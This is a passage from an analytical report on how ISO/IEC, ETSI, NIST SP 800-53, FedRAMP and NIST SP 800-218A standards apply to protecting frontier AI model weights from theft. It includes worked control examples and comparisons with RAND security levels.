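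Anthropic lists certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 on a help page about its commercial products. The page gives no scope statement and directs readers to the company's trust portal for the documents.

Scope statements can be much more detailed. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft covers the Azure cloud, the Dynamics 365 business software and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". It refers to a numbered version of the Statement of Applicability and lists the locations in scope over several pages. But a developer that rents machines from a certified cloud provider must decide which of its own staff can read the weights.

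An outsider can reasonably infer from OpenAI's certificate that auditors examined how the company manages security for the listed services. The servers that run those services hold copies of the weights of released models, so some weights are probably within the certificate's scope. The outsider can also infer that OpenAI regularly assesses risks, audits itself and has named people responsible for the remaining risks.

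The certificate does not show whether the risk assessment treats weights as a separate asset, which attackers it considers, or how much risk the company accepted. It also does not cover models still in training. OpenAI may protect its training clusters better than its products, but a list of products does not show whether it does.

To learn more, a customer would have to ask for the Statement of Applicability and for the risk assessment's entry on weight theft. OpenAI lists its Statement on its portal. The version matters because, according to IsecT, a company can change its Statement without affecting its certificate. Salesforce has separate certificates and Statements for Slack and for its main services, so its customers also need to ask for the right one.

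### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same management-system structure to the development and use of AI. Its controls cover areas such as training data quality, documentation, the life cycle of AI systems and responsibilities shared with suppliers. Anthropic cited its certificate as support for its commitments to responsible AI development.

The most useful addition for weight security is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A company doing an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment may count only its own losses, but a stolen model could harm people with no connection to the company. A developer that has already studied how criminals might misuse its model can use the results to score the consequences of theft. The standard doesn't require this, and none of its controls specifies how to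 stop someone from copying the weights.

### ISO/IEC 27090 on model theft

ISO/IEC 27090 deals with model theft directly, but only as guidance. According to its official scope, it is meant to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI systems. The Serbian standards body (ISS) lists the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026 in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

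IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* summarises the standard, which covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page on the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One is "model stealing", the theft of the intellectual property in a trained model. Others include poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect, which could help a developer find everywhere its weights are exposed.

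IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring insiders. This is a serious omission for weights, because the people who can copy them most easily work for the developer. The standard also gives each threat one page, which leaves little room to distinguish an amateur from an intelligence service. A developer could use the standard as a checklist for its risk assessment, but would need other sources to decide how strong its defences should be.

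### ETSI EN 304 223

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. According to the news service Wired-Gov, the standard builds on British and American government guidelines and on a UK code of practice, which the British government plans to align with the standard.

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) mentions model weights. Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential, but the standard does not define "proportionate" or refer to the strength of the attacker. It gives data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data as examples of AI-specific attacks for threat modelling, but not model theft.

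Some of its other provisions are more concrete:

- Developers must create separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce the separation and give each user only the access they need.
- Developers that offer an API must apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access, which makes it harder to reverse engineer the model.
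- Developers should check whether users could work out non-public aspects of the model from its outputs. This is a recommendation.

ETSI also lets system operators consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls. A company that builds a model and runs it on its own infrastructure counts as both developer and system operator. It must therefore protect its weights proportionately, but it has considerable freedom to decide what is proportionate.

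## NIST SP 800-53: matching individual controls to model weights

How well ISO/IEC 27001 certification protects weights depends on how much risk the company accepts. SP 800-53 leaves less to the organisation's discretion, because NIST writes out each safeguard and marks where the organisation must supply its own details. Most of the work of applying SP 800-53 to model weights is supplying those details.

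### Families, enhancements and blanks

NIST gives each of the catalogue's 20 families a two-letter code, such as AC for access control or SC for system and communications protection. A family contains base controls, many of which have enhancements that add a function or make the control stronger. SC-28(1), the encryption requirement for stored data, is an enhancement of SC-28. An organisation that selects an enhancement must implement its base control too. The numbers show only the order in which NIST added the entries, so the higher number of SC-28(3) does not make it stronger or more important than SC-28(1).

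Each control has a short statement of what the organisation must do, followed by a discussion with explanations and examples. Organisations can use the discussion as they need it.

Many control statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. In an "assignment" it writes whatever it likes, and in a "selection" it picks from NIST's list. SC-28 has one of each. The organisation selects confidentiality, integrity or both, then writes down the information it will protect. If it selected only integrity, it could satisfy the base control by keeping checkpoints on write-once disks that every employee can read. SC-28(1) would rule this out because it covers both disclosure and modification.

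Once an organisation fills in a blank in a control, the value becomes part of that control, and assessors judge the system against the completed statement. An organisation can use one control several times with different values. For example, a developer could apply SC-28(1) to customers' conversations and again, with stricter values, to model weights.

A system can also inherit controls that someone else operates. For example, a developer that rents machines inherits the cloud provider's locks and guards. NIST warns that a shared control can become a single point of failure, and that splitting a control between two parties creates risk if their responsibilities are unclear. Each party may assume, for instance, that the other is restricting access to the encryption keys.

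### The three baselines

SP 800-53 has 1,196 controls and enhancements, according to *NIST 800-53 Rev 4 vs Rev 5* by the compliance software vendor SaltyCloud, though that figure seems to include entries NIST has withdrawn. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, puts 149 of them in the low baseline and 287 in the moderate one. The high baseline has 370, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* on myctrl.tools, an online browser for the catalogue. More than half of the entries are therefore in none of the three baselines, and organisations decide for themselves whether they need them.

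The August 2025 release did not change these numbers. It added three entries and revised one, SI-7(12), but did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, last updated July 2026).

Higher baselines add many more access control entries than supply chain entries. The access control family has 11 entries in the low baseline, 39 in the moderate and 46 in the high, while the supply chain family has 11, 12 and 14. A developer worried about tampered hardware therefore gains only three supply chain entries by moving from the low baseline to the high one.

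A baseline is a starting point that organisations tailor. They can drop controls that do not apply, substitute others, set any parameters left open, and add controls from the rest of the catalogue. NIST requires them to record the reason for each removal and have a responsible official approve it. But cost, schedule and performance all count as legitimate considerations, and a private developer appoints its own official.

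### Control by control

The table below applies the four-way test to the controls that matter most for stored weights.

| Control | Baselines | What the developer has to decide | Fit for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-2, security categorisation | All | No blanks, but someone must recognise that the system holds weights | Fits as written |
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate, high | Whose work requires access, and how often to review it | Fits once filled in |
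| SC-28(1), encryption of stored information | Moderate, high | Which information, on which media | Fits once filled in |
| SC-12, key management | All | How to generate, distribute, store, give access to and destroy keys | Fits once filled in |
| CM-8, component inventory | All | What to record about each component | Fits in name only |
| CM-12, information location | Moderate, high | Which information to locate | Fits once filled in |
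| AU-2 and AU-6, logging and log review | All | Which events to log, and how often to review them | Fits once filled in |
| SI-7, integrity | Moderate, high | Which software, firmware and information to check | Fits once filled in against tampering; in name only against copying |
| SR-6, supplier reviews | Moderate, high | How often to review suppliers | Fits once filled in, if the supplier cooperates |
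| SR-4, provenance | None | Which components and data to trace | Fits once filled in, but the developer must choose to add it |
| Limit on the number of copies | No control | | No counterpart |

RA-2 applies easily to weights because it covers all the information on a system. But a single high rating brings in the whole high baseline, so a store of secret weights also gets controls meant for systems that need high availability. For instance, CP-6 requires an alternate storage site, and CP-9(5), which is only in the high baseline, requires the organisation to transfer backups there. This adds to the copies of the weights that the developer has to defend. NIST lists both as controls that support only availability, so a developer may use the version in a lower baseline, or drop them if the lower baseline has none. To do so, it must already have rated availability lower, support the decision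 with a risk assessment, and keep the protection of security-relevant information intact.

AC-6 allows users and programs only the access they need for "assigned organizational tasks", but the employer assigns the tasks. If a company gives 300 researchers work that involves opening weight files, all 300 can have access without violating AC-6. RAND's SL3 goes further by requiring restricted interfaces so that most staff never read the weights. A developer can get the same result from AC-6 if it first redesigns the work so that most staff don't need to read them. AC-6 is more immediately useful for programs. For example, the service that saves checkpoints needs permission to write new files but not to read old ones, so AC-6 is a good reason to deny it permission to read them.

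Encryption protects weights only if the keys are also protected, and SC-12 leaves almost all key management requirements to the organisation. The high baseline adds SC-12(1), which requires that information stay available if users lose their keys. NIST describes escrow (leaving a spare key with a trusted party) as the common practice. A spare key to the weights could itself be stolen, and RAND's SL5 requires keys that no one can recover. A developer would therefore have to depart from the high baseline to reach SL5. Two helpful enhancements are not in any baseline. SC-12(6) has an organisation keep physical control of its keys when an outside provider encrypts its stored data, and SC-28(3) puts keys in protected storage such as a dedicated chip.

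CM-8 is the clearest case of a control that fits weights poorly despite its name. It requires an inventory of system components, such as servers, disks and switches. Even a perfect inventory might not show which servers hold weights, or how many copies an engineer made last week. Developers need CM-12, which requires a record of where specified information is, and its enhancement CM-12(1), which adds automated tools. They need the automation because training software creates copies by itself, and a list kept by hand would be out of date within hours.

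Logs can show that a model was stolen, but the model cannot be recalled, so a log's value depends on how quickly someone acts on it. A monthly review may be enough to catch expense fraud, but a thief could copy a model in a night. The high baseline makes logs hard to falsify by storing them on a physically separate system (AU-9(2)) and protecting them cryptographically (AU-9(3)). In its discussion of AC-5, separation of duties, NIST also advises that staff who administer access should not administer audit functions.

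SI-7 detects unauthorised changes, but copying a checkpoint does not change it, so integrity checks do not reveal the theft. The control can still help indirectly if the developer applies it to the software and firmware that handle the weights, since an attacker may need to alter them before copying anything. The enhancements that verify the boot process and protect boot firmware, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), are not in any baseline. They would be most useful for the management plane.

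Supplier reviews under SR-6 have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 27001's supplier controls, because a chip maker can refuse to open its firmware to inspection. The high baseline adds SR-9, which covers tamper resistance and detection, but leaves SR-6(1), which covers testing and analysis of suppliers' products, optional.

### A checkpoint store with the blanks filled in

Suppose a developer's training run lasts 60 days and saves a checkpoint every four hours to a dedicated storage system in its own data centre. Two services use the system, one to write checkpoints and the other to load them after a failure. The developer has adopted the high baseline and wants to make the checkpoints hard to steal.

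In the table, italics mark the values that the developer chose. The last column shows how much guidance NIST gives on choosing them.

| Control | Requirement for the store | Guidance on the value |
|---|---|---|
| RA-2 | Rate the store *high* for confidentiality and integrity and *moderate* for availability | FIPS 199 defines each level |
| SC-28(1) | Encrypt *all model weights, including complete and partial checkpoints*, on *every disk, snapshot and backup* | None on which information or media |
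| SC-13 | Use *AES-256 in validated modules* for *all stored weights* | Points to FIPS-validated and NSA-approved cryptography |
| SC-12 | Generate *a new key for each run in a hardware security module, release it only to the two checkpoint services, and destroy it 30 days after the run* | Points to other NIST publications on managing keys; none on who should have them |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts to *four named storage administrators* | None on how many people |
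| AC-6(7) | Review the privileges of *everyone with an account on the store* every *30 days* | None on how often |
| CM-12 and CM-12(1) | Record the location of *every file that contains weights*, and search *all storage, research servers and laptops* for others | None on which information |
| AU-2 | Log *every read, copy and export of a checkpoint, every key request and every change of permissions* | General examples of events |
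| AU-6 | Review the logs *continuously with software, and daily by a person*, for *reads by any account except the loading service* | None on how often |
| SI-7(1) | Check the cryptographic hash of *each checkpoint* *before a service loads it* | A list of moments to choose from |
| SR-6 | Review *the makers of the disks, controllers and storage software* every *year* | None on how often |

The developer rated availability moderate, though this was the hardest rating to settle. If the store burned down, the developer could lose a very expensive training run, which suggests a high rating. But the accelerators also hold the current weights in memory and could save a new checkpoint elsewhere, so the loss would be severe only if the cluster failed at the same time. The moderate baseline lets the developer skip transferring backups to another site under CP-9(5), but it still requires the alternate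 site itself under CP-6.

The completed requirements would protect against several kinds of theft. Someone who steals a disk gets only encrypted data. A storage administrator can copy the files but cannot get the key, and any attempt to get it appears in a log that the administrator does not control. If a researcher saves a private copy of a checkpoint on a laptop, the next search should find it.

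Encryption controls would not stop an attacker who takes over the loading service, which has to read the weights to do its job. An engineer who can change the training code could also make it write an extra, unencrypted copy somewhere else. Change control and integrity checks on that code make this harder, and the remaining defence is to limit what can leave the network. SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, is not in any baseline.

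The run also produces 360 checkpoints, and nothing in the table limits how many the store keeps. The developer therefore adds a rule to keep only the latest six and one from each week, about 14 in all. This has almost no downside and removes hundreds of full copies of earlier versions of the model.

A less careful developer could use the same controls and get a much weaker store. It could keep the keys on the storage servers, allow 200 privileged accounts, and review those accounts every two years and the logs once a quarter. An assessor who compared the system with the completed control statements might find no fault. The assessor could question whether these values suit a high-impact system, but NIST gives no numbers that the developer must meet.

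The developer could also replace a control with a compensating control. NIST accepts technical infeasibility, cost and harm to the business as reasons, so it would allow this if encryption slowed the saving of checkpoints too much. The substitute should give equivalent or comparable protection, and the developer must explain why it does and accept the remaining risk. A locked room with cameras would be a poor substitute for encrypting weights, because it protects unencrypted disks reasonably well against burglars but not against storage administrators.

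The Foundation for American Innovation concluded that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems and access to them, and recommended treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. The worked example supports this recommendation but suggests that the gap is narrower. SP 800-53 has most of the controls a checkpoint store needs, but it does not set their parameter values or indicate that checkpoints need strict ones. NIST notes that organisations can benefit from agreeing on values. Frontier developers could do this for weights without waiting for a new standard, and could formalise the values in a published overlay.

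### What the baselines assume

NIST's baselines assume, among other things, that information stays useful for days or weeks, that several people use each system, and that systems are networked and "general purpose in nature". These assumptions suit ordinary office systems, but a training cluster full of accelerators does not fit the last one well. NIST warns that some baseline controls may not apply where an assumption fails.

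A second list gives five assumptions that the baselines do not address. These are that "insider threats exist within organizations", that advanced persistent threats do too, that systems process classified information, that the law requires special protection for some information, and that systems communicate across different security domains. NIST says that an organisation will probably need more controls from the catalogue if any of these apply. Revision 4 had the same exclusions, and NIST kept them when it moved the baselines into their own volume.

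At least two of these conditions apply to any frontier developer. Its staff can access the weights, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them. So by NIST's account, the high baseline is probably not enough for frontier weights, however well the developer implements it.

The baselines include some controls that help against insiders and states, although NIST did not choose the set as a whole to be sufficient against them. All three baselines include training on insider threats (AT-2(2)). The moderate and high baselines also require organisations to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals (AC-2(13)) and to log the use of privileged functions (AC-6(9)). NIST describes this logging as a way to help mitigate both threats. The control for a full insider threat programme (PM-12) is outside the baselines because it applies to the entire organisation.

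The exclusions matter when a company says that it protects its weights "to the NIST high baseline". This means the company started from 370 entries, tailored them and set the values that the controls leave open. The claim is good evidence of defences against ordinary criminals, but weak evidence of protection against RAND's OC3, which includes insiders, and weaker still against the state attackers of OC4 and OC5. It would be more informative if the company described what it added to the baseline and which values it chose for the controls on weights.

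Much of what a developer would add is already in the catalogue. Several entries that belong to no baseline correspond closely to measures that RAND recommends:

- AC-3(2) requires two people to approve an action, which could include copying weights.
- SI-4(18) covers the analysis of outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration.
- RA-10, threat hunting, has staff search for intruders who have already evaded the other controls.
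- CA-8(2) adds red team exercises, which simulate an attack by a real adversary, to the penetration testing that the high baseline already requires.

Under CA-8(2), the organisation defines the exercise, so a developer can specify the outside attack test that RAND requires from SL3. It can also record the control as implemented after a short test in which its own staff use only public information.

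## FedRAMP: authorising a cloud service

Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor and federal officials examine what a cloud provider has done, an outside check that voluntary users of SP 800-53 lack. But the programme exists to protect the government's information. Model weights belong to the developer, so FedRAMP protects them only where protecting the government's data requires it.

### From boundary to authorisation

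In the established route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, the provider first sets the authorisation boundary by listing the servers, software and outside services that make up its service. The assessment covers what is on this list. The provider then implements the baseline for the service's impact level and hires an independent assessor to test the controls. According to the assessment firm Schellman, both a federal agency and FedRAMP review and approve the result on the traditional path.

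Before using a cloud service that FedRAMP has approved, each agency must still accept the risk and issue its own authorisation to operate. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that far too many people mistook its authorisation for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. It now issues "certifications" instead, and it has replaced the low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D. Class A is new. It serves providers that plan to reach a higher class later, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

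After approval, a provider must keep finding, fixing and reporting weaknesses, or it loses its certification. FedRAMP renamed this work from "continuous monitoring" to "ongoing certification" because most providers had come to equate the old term with vulnerability scans. The 2026 rules also replace the formal plans for fixing known weaknesses with a list of accepted ones, because providers mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. The list is a more honest record, but attackers can still exploit the weaknesses on it.

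The independent assessor has a conflict of interest, because the company under assessment chooses and pays the firm. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, also found problems with the government's review. FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, although its reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protects information that moves from server to server. This is one case under the old process, and it doesn't show that most authorisations are unsound. But a developer that puts weights in another company's cloud needs to know how the provider protects data moving between servers, and an authorisation doesn't guarantee that the provider has explained this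 to reviewers.

### FedRAMP 20x at the end of 2026

FedRAMP 20x is a new route meant to replace Rev5. Providers show their security mainly through measured outcomes, called "Key Security Indicators", instead of written descriptions of their controls. For example, a provider could supply live data on how many of its accounts use multi-factor login instead of a paragraph about its login policy. Assessors validate this information and attest to its quality, according to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*. FedRAMP certifies the service directly, so the provider no longer needs an agency sponsor.

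FedRAMP tested 20x at the low and moderate levels in pilots in 2025 and early 2026, and announced in June 2026 that it was open to all providers (*Propelling Change*, 2026). By early November, the AI search company Perplexity had the first full 20x certification at Class C (K. Sophie Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026). Seven services had Class A certification, and nearly 100 products had started the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one at Class B.

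No service has a 20x certification at Class D, the successor to FedRAMP High. The consultancy Lazarus Alliance reports in *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) that FedRAMP has delayed the Class D pilot to January 2027 and extended this phase of the work to at least June. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, so if the work overruns, new services could temporarily have no route to the top class. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028.

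So far, 20x has also been limited to services that run on infrastructure with a Rev5 certification. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, describes services on their own physical infrastructure as "rare" and says rules for them will come in 2027. An AI developer that builds its own data centres falls into this group, though such services may be rare among cloud services generally.

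A change that takes effect immediately makes Rev5 less useful for protecting weights. FedRAMP used to set many of the values that SP 800-53 leaves blank, so providers at the same level had to meet the same minimums. It has now removed most of these values and expects providers to set their own and compete on quality. It also expects government-validated encryption only for sensitive data, and no longer assumes that all of an agency's data is sensitive. Providers must document their choices for agencies to judge, but an agency has much less reason to ask how a provider encrypts its own model than how it encrypts the agency's records.

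### Which copies of the weights are in scope

FedRAMP's current boundary rule, in its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), requires a provider to include everything likely to handle "federal customer data" or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In October 2025 FedRAMP changed the wording from "federal information" to "federal customer data", which *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) describes as a clarification, not a change of substance.

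Under either wording, ordinary weights are not the data the rule protects, because they come from the developer's training run and copying them reveals no agency's records. But the systems that hold them can fall inside the boundary for other reasons. The table applies the rule to the copies a typical developer might have.

| Copy of the weights | Does the system handle agencies' data? | Could tampering there affect that data? | Inside the boundary? |
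|---|---|---|---|
| On inference servers for the government service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the store that supplies those servers | No | Yes | Probably |
| Checkpoints on the training cluster | No | Possibly, through a corrupted model | Arguable |
| On research machines | No | Unlikely | No |
| On inference servers for commercial customers | No | Only if the two services share systems | No |
| A version trained further on an agency's records | Yes, during training | Yes | Yes |

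The training cluster is the hardest case. An attacker who tampers with a training run could produce a model that mishandles agencies' data once it is in service. In this respect the cluster resembles the system that builds a provider's software, and a cautious provider would include it in the boundary. But the developer can test a finished model and verify the files before deploying them, so tampering on the cluster may not be "likely" to reach federal data. An earlier draft of the boundary guidance, quoted by the National Law Review, gave development environments as an example of what may lie outside the boundary. The provider decides and documents its decision. I expect most to leave the cluster out, since including it adds cost and no agency needs it.

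Even a weight store inside the boundary may get little protection against copying. FedRAMP lets providers assign security categories to parts of a service separately, depending on the information each part handles or affects. A provider could reasonably rate the store high for integrity, because a corrupted model could harm agencies, and low for confidentiality, because the store contains none of their data.

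FedRAMP keeps the scope narrow deliberately. The law requires it to write boundary guidance that improves the "protection of Federal information", and FedRAMP argues that overly broad boundaries complicate assessments with components that hardly matter to the service. A developer may describe its training cluster in a supplement to its package, but it must mark that material as separate, and the certification does not cover the cluster.

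### When another company hosts the model

A model cannot hold a FedRAMP certification. Anthropic tells its public-sector customers that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that compliance depends on the platform that runs them. Agencies can use its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work, or through Google's Vertex AI with extra government controls. Both have FedRAMP High authorisation, as does Anthropic's own application, Claude for Government.

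Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, and it also sells Claude Enterprise, which has no FedRAMP authorisation. The same model therefore runs in both authorised and unauthorised environments. This makes sense for agencies, because their data stays in the authorised services. A thief, however, can take the model from whichever environment is easiest to attack. Claude Enterprise may be just as well defended, but the other services' authorisations are not evidence of that.

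OpenAI's certification also covers particular products. It applies to versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* distinguishes from the commercial platforms. These versions launched without some of the commercial features. When FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on its priority list for AI services, one reason it listed was guaranteed "data separation and protection", which concerns customers' data.

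Hosting can make the hosted copy more secure. At SL3, RAND asks developers that store weights in the cloud to use a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as GovCloud. But SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a cloud company running the model as its own product. At SL4, RAND rejects any cloud arrangement unless the developer's hardware has at least a separate room.

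FedRAMP is becoming more flexible about outside hosts. An older FedRAMP draft required external services that handle federal data to be inside the boundary or in a system authorised at the same impact level. Under the current rules, the provider documents how and why it uses each outside resource and what it does to reduce the risk. According to FedRAMP (2026), its public marketplace has listed these resources for each service since November 2026, with certified and uncertified ones shown separately. Outsiders can use the list to see who else a service depends on, and possibly who else holds a copy of its model.

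### FedRAMP High as part of SL4

SL4 does not require the certification itself, so a developer can avoid the boundary problem by applying the FedRAMP High controls to its weights, including those on the training cluster and in research copies, instead of to federal data. However, no FedRAMP assessor or federal official would then check the work. A developer could partly make up for this by hiring an experienced FedRAMP assessor to test its weight storage privately against the High baseline.

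If a developer does all this properly and then faces an OC4 operation, the kind that SL4 should stop, the attackers would probably start with simple methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts. The High controls address all of these. They also make logs hard to falsify, so an intruder has less time before someone notices. An independent assessment would be good evidence that the simple methods no longer work easily.

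FedRAMP authorisation would be poor evidence that a service can withstand more expensive attacks. A state can use a software flaw that nobody else knows about, recruit an administrator or tamper with hardware before delivery, and NIST did not choose its baselines to withstand advanced persistent threats. FedRAMP's September proposal describes its top class, Class D, as suitable where a failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life, but does not say which attackers a service should stop. A service could meet the High baseline without a hardware cap on outgoing data, which could let an attacker copy out a whole model overnight. RAND adds the cap and repeated tests of whether weights can be smuggled out as separate SL4 requirements, so it evidently did not expect FedRAMP High to cover them.

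The Class D plans include a set of indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence, which is the closest they come to addressing a state adversary. RAND's SL4 has a similar measure, the vetting of investors. But according to Lazarus Alliance's summary of the detailed October proposal, the provider only has to track foreign influence, and each agency decides what is acceptable. Tracking could reveal a hostile investor, but it would not help against an intelligence service that owns no shares in the provider.

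Work on higher levels of security also builds on FedRAMP High. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a set of draft controls for frontier AI development, starts from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which adds several sets of requirements to FedRAMP High.

RAND's reference is also getting out of date, because the baseline it named in 2024 has since lost most of its fixed values. FedRAMP expects the future 20x version of Class D to provide more assurance than the Rev5 version. A developer that claims to meet this part of SL4 should therefore name the version it used.

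## NIST SP 800-218A: secure development of AI models

SP 800-218A is about building AI models, so it already identifies model weights as something to protect, whereas under ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53 and FedRAMP someone has to decide whether weights need protection. Its recommendations on weights are the most specific in the four standards, but developers don't have to follow them.

### The framework and its AI profile

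SP 800-218A extends a general guide for anyone who writes software, SP 800-218, which sets out the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). NIST released the latest final text, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in February 2022. The project's web page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, sorts the practices into four groups:

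- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, tools and working environments.
- Protect the Software (PS) covers unauthorised access and tampering.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, coding and testing.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers flaws that turn up after release.

Each practice contains numbered tasks, so PS.1.3 is the third task under practice PS.1. The examples that accompany the tasks are optional because the framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the organisation.

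SP 800-218A is a "community profile", NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to one use. It is for organisations that develop generative AI or "dual-use foundation models", companies that build products on such models, and their customers. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Frontier models fit this definition, and none of the other three standards singles out such a class of models.

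The profile has 48 tasks. Forty-two come from the SSDF, a few of them reworded, and six are new. Three of the new tasks cover checking and preparing training data, one protecting that data from access and tampering, one monitoring development environments, and one, PS.1.3, protecting weights. Booth and colleagues rated 21 tasks high priority, 22 medium and 5 low. Every task under PS.1 is rated high, but so is almost half the list, so the ratings give a developer only limited help in deciding where to start.

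The profile adds three kinds of numbered items to most tasks. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should think about doing, and a note (N) is background. Ten tasks have no additions, so the developer follows the SSDF for those. It needs to read the SSDF alongside the profile for the other tasks too.

### Who can reach the weights

Practice PS.1 in the SSDF protects code. SP 800-218A extends it to "code and data", which matters because weights are not code in the usual sense, since nobody writes them or can review them line by line.

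Task PS.1.1 is to store code so that only authorised people, tools and services can access it. The profile recommends the same protection for models, weights, training pipelines and reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). Its strictest recommendation on weights is "Permit indirect access only to model weights."

To follow this recommendation, a developer would put a service between its staff and the weight files. A researcher could send the model a prompt, start a training run or request an evaluation, and the service would load the weights itself. No employee's account would have permission to open the files. An accompanying consideration suggests "preventing all human access to model weights", which would also rule out emergency access for storage administrators.

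The profile does not define "indirect" access. An engineer who writes a script for the cluster never opens a weight file, but the script can copy one. A researcher who studies a model's internals through a debugging tool may see the weights themselves. If both count as indirect access, nearly any existing workflow complies. RAND's SL3 avoids this problem by requiring either a vetted software interface or an environment that restricts output. A developer that takes the recommendation seriously needs a similar rule, for instance that no interface returns weights and that a second person reviews any code that runs alongside the weights.

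PS.1.1 also recommends minimising direct access to models "regardless of where they are stored or executed". This includes weights in an accelerator's memory during training, which SP 800-53's encryption control for stored data does not cover.

Task PS.1.3, the one devoted to weights, adds further measures to the list of safeguards from encryption to air gaps that it suggests in proportion to risk:

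- The developer should keep weights separate from training, testing and fine-tuning data. Many people have good reasons to read datasets, and separate storage with separate permissions stops that access from extending to the model.
- It should restrict access to weights, configuration parameters and services during development to those who need it.
- It should continuously monitor the integrity of the weights and, for closed models, their confidentiality.

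SP 800-218A recommends monitoring the confidentiality and integrity of model weights but does not describe a method. Monitoring integrity is routine because a program can recompute a file's cryptographic hash and compare it with the recorded one. Confidentiality is harder to monitor because copying a file does not change it, so the developer has to look for other signs of copying. It could record which account opened each checkpoint, compare the reads with the schedule of training and evaluation jobs, and search other storage for copies.

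PS.1.3 works best with SP 800-53. The SSDF's references map PS.1.1 to controls including AC-6, SC-12 and SC-28, and a developer can fill the blank in SC-28(1) with PS.1.3's phrase "all model weights".

### Securing and monitoring the development environment

Practice PO.5 covers the environments where staff train and test models, which hold most copies of unreleased weights. Task PO.5.1 is to separate these environments and protect each one. In practice a developer would give data preparation, training, evaluation and release their own networks and accounts, so that a password stolen from one would not open the others. The profile adds least privilege for training pipelines and model registries (catalogues of trained versions). It also recommends continuous monitoring for "plaintext secrets", such as a storage key left readable in a script, because anyone who finds the key can decrypt every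 checkpoint it unlocks.

The SSDF's examples are more concrete. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision, suggests tightly restricting connections in and out of each environment, allowing only necessary internet access, and minimising direct human access to systems such as build services. For weights, blocking unnecessary outgoing connections is probably the most useful of these, since a thief inside the cluster still has to move the files out. But it is one optional example among ten, and it sets no limit on how much data can leave.

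PO.5.1 also recommends limiting the rate at which people can use a model during development. This could slow an insider trying to reconstruct an unreleased model from its outputs, but it would not prevent someone from copying the model's files.

Task PO.5.2 covers the computers that developers work on, and the profile adds nothing to the SSDF for this task. The SSDF's general examples, which include multi-factor login and separate machines for development work, are sensible but do not stop a researcher from keeping weights on a laptop. A recommendation under PO.5.1 limits sensitive development data to approved locations, so a developer could ban weights from laptops by classing the weights as sensitive and approving only servers.

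PO.5.3, a new task, is to continuously monitor software in development environments for suspicious activity, explicitly including components that host weights. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model "passes a risk threshold", but the developer sets the threshold. One developer might investigate whenever an account reads a full checkpoint outside a scheduled job, or a storage server sends more than 50 gigabytes to a machine outside the cluster. Another could set the transfer limit at ten terabytes, which might be larger than its whole model.

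The profile also includes "theft of AI model weights" among its example threats for Task PW.1.1, which is to model the threats to the software. The examples in the European standard EN 304 223 do not include it. Booth and colleagues suggest considering periodic updates to the analysis for later versions and derivatives of a model, which is sound advice because each version may be more attractive to thieves than the last.

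### Provenance, integrity and the pipeline

SP 800-218A is stronger than the other three standards on where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. SP 800-53's provenance control, SR-4, is optional even for high-impact systems, whereas the profile follows the model through development:

| Stage | What the profile recommends | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Verify its integrity and, where known, its origin; look for signs of poisoning; record which data has no known origin | PW.3.1, PW.3.2 |
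| Acquired models and components | Verify integrity and provenance, then scan and test them before use | PW.4.4 |
| Saving the model | Consider file formats that make it harder to hide malicious content | PW.6.1 |
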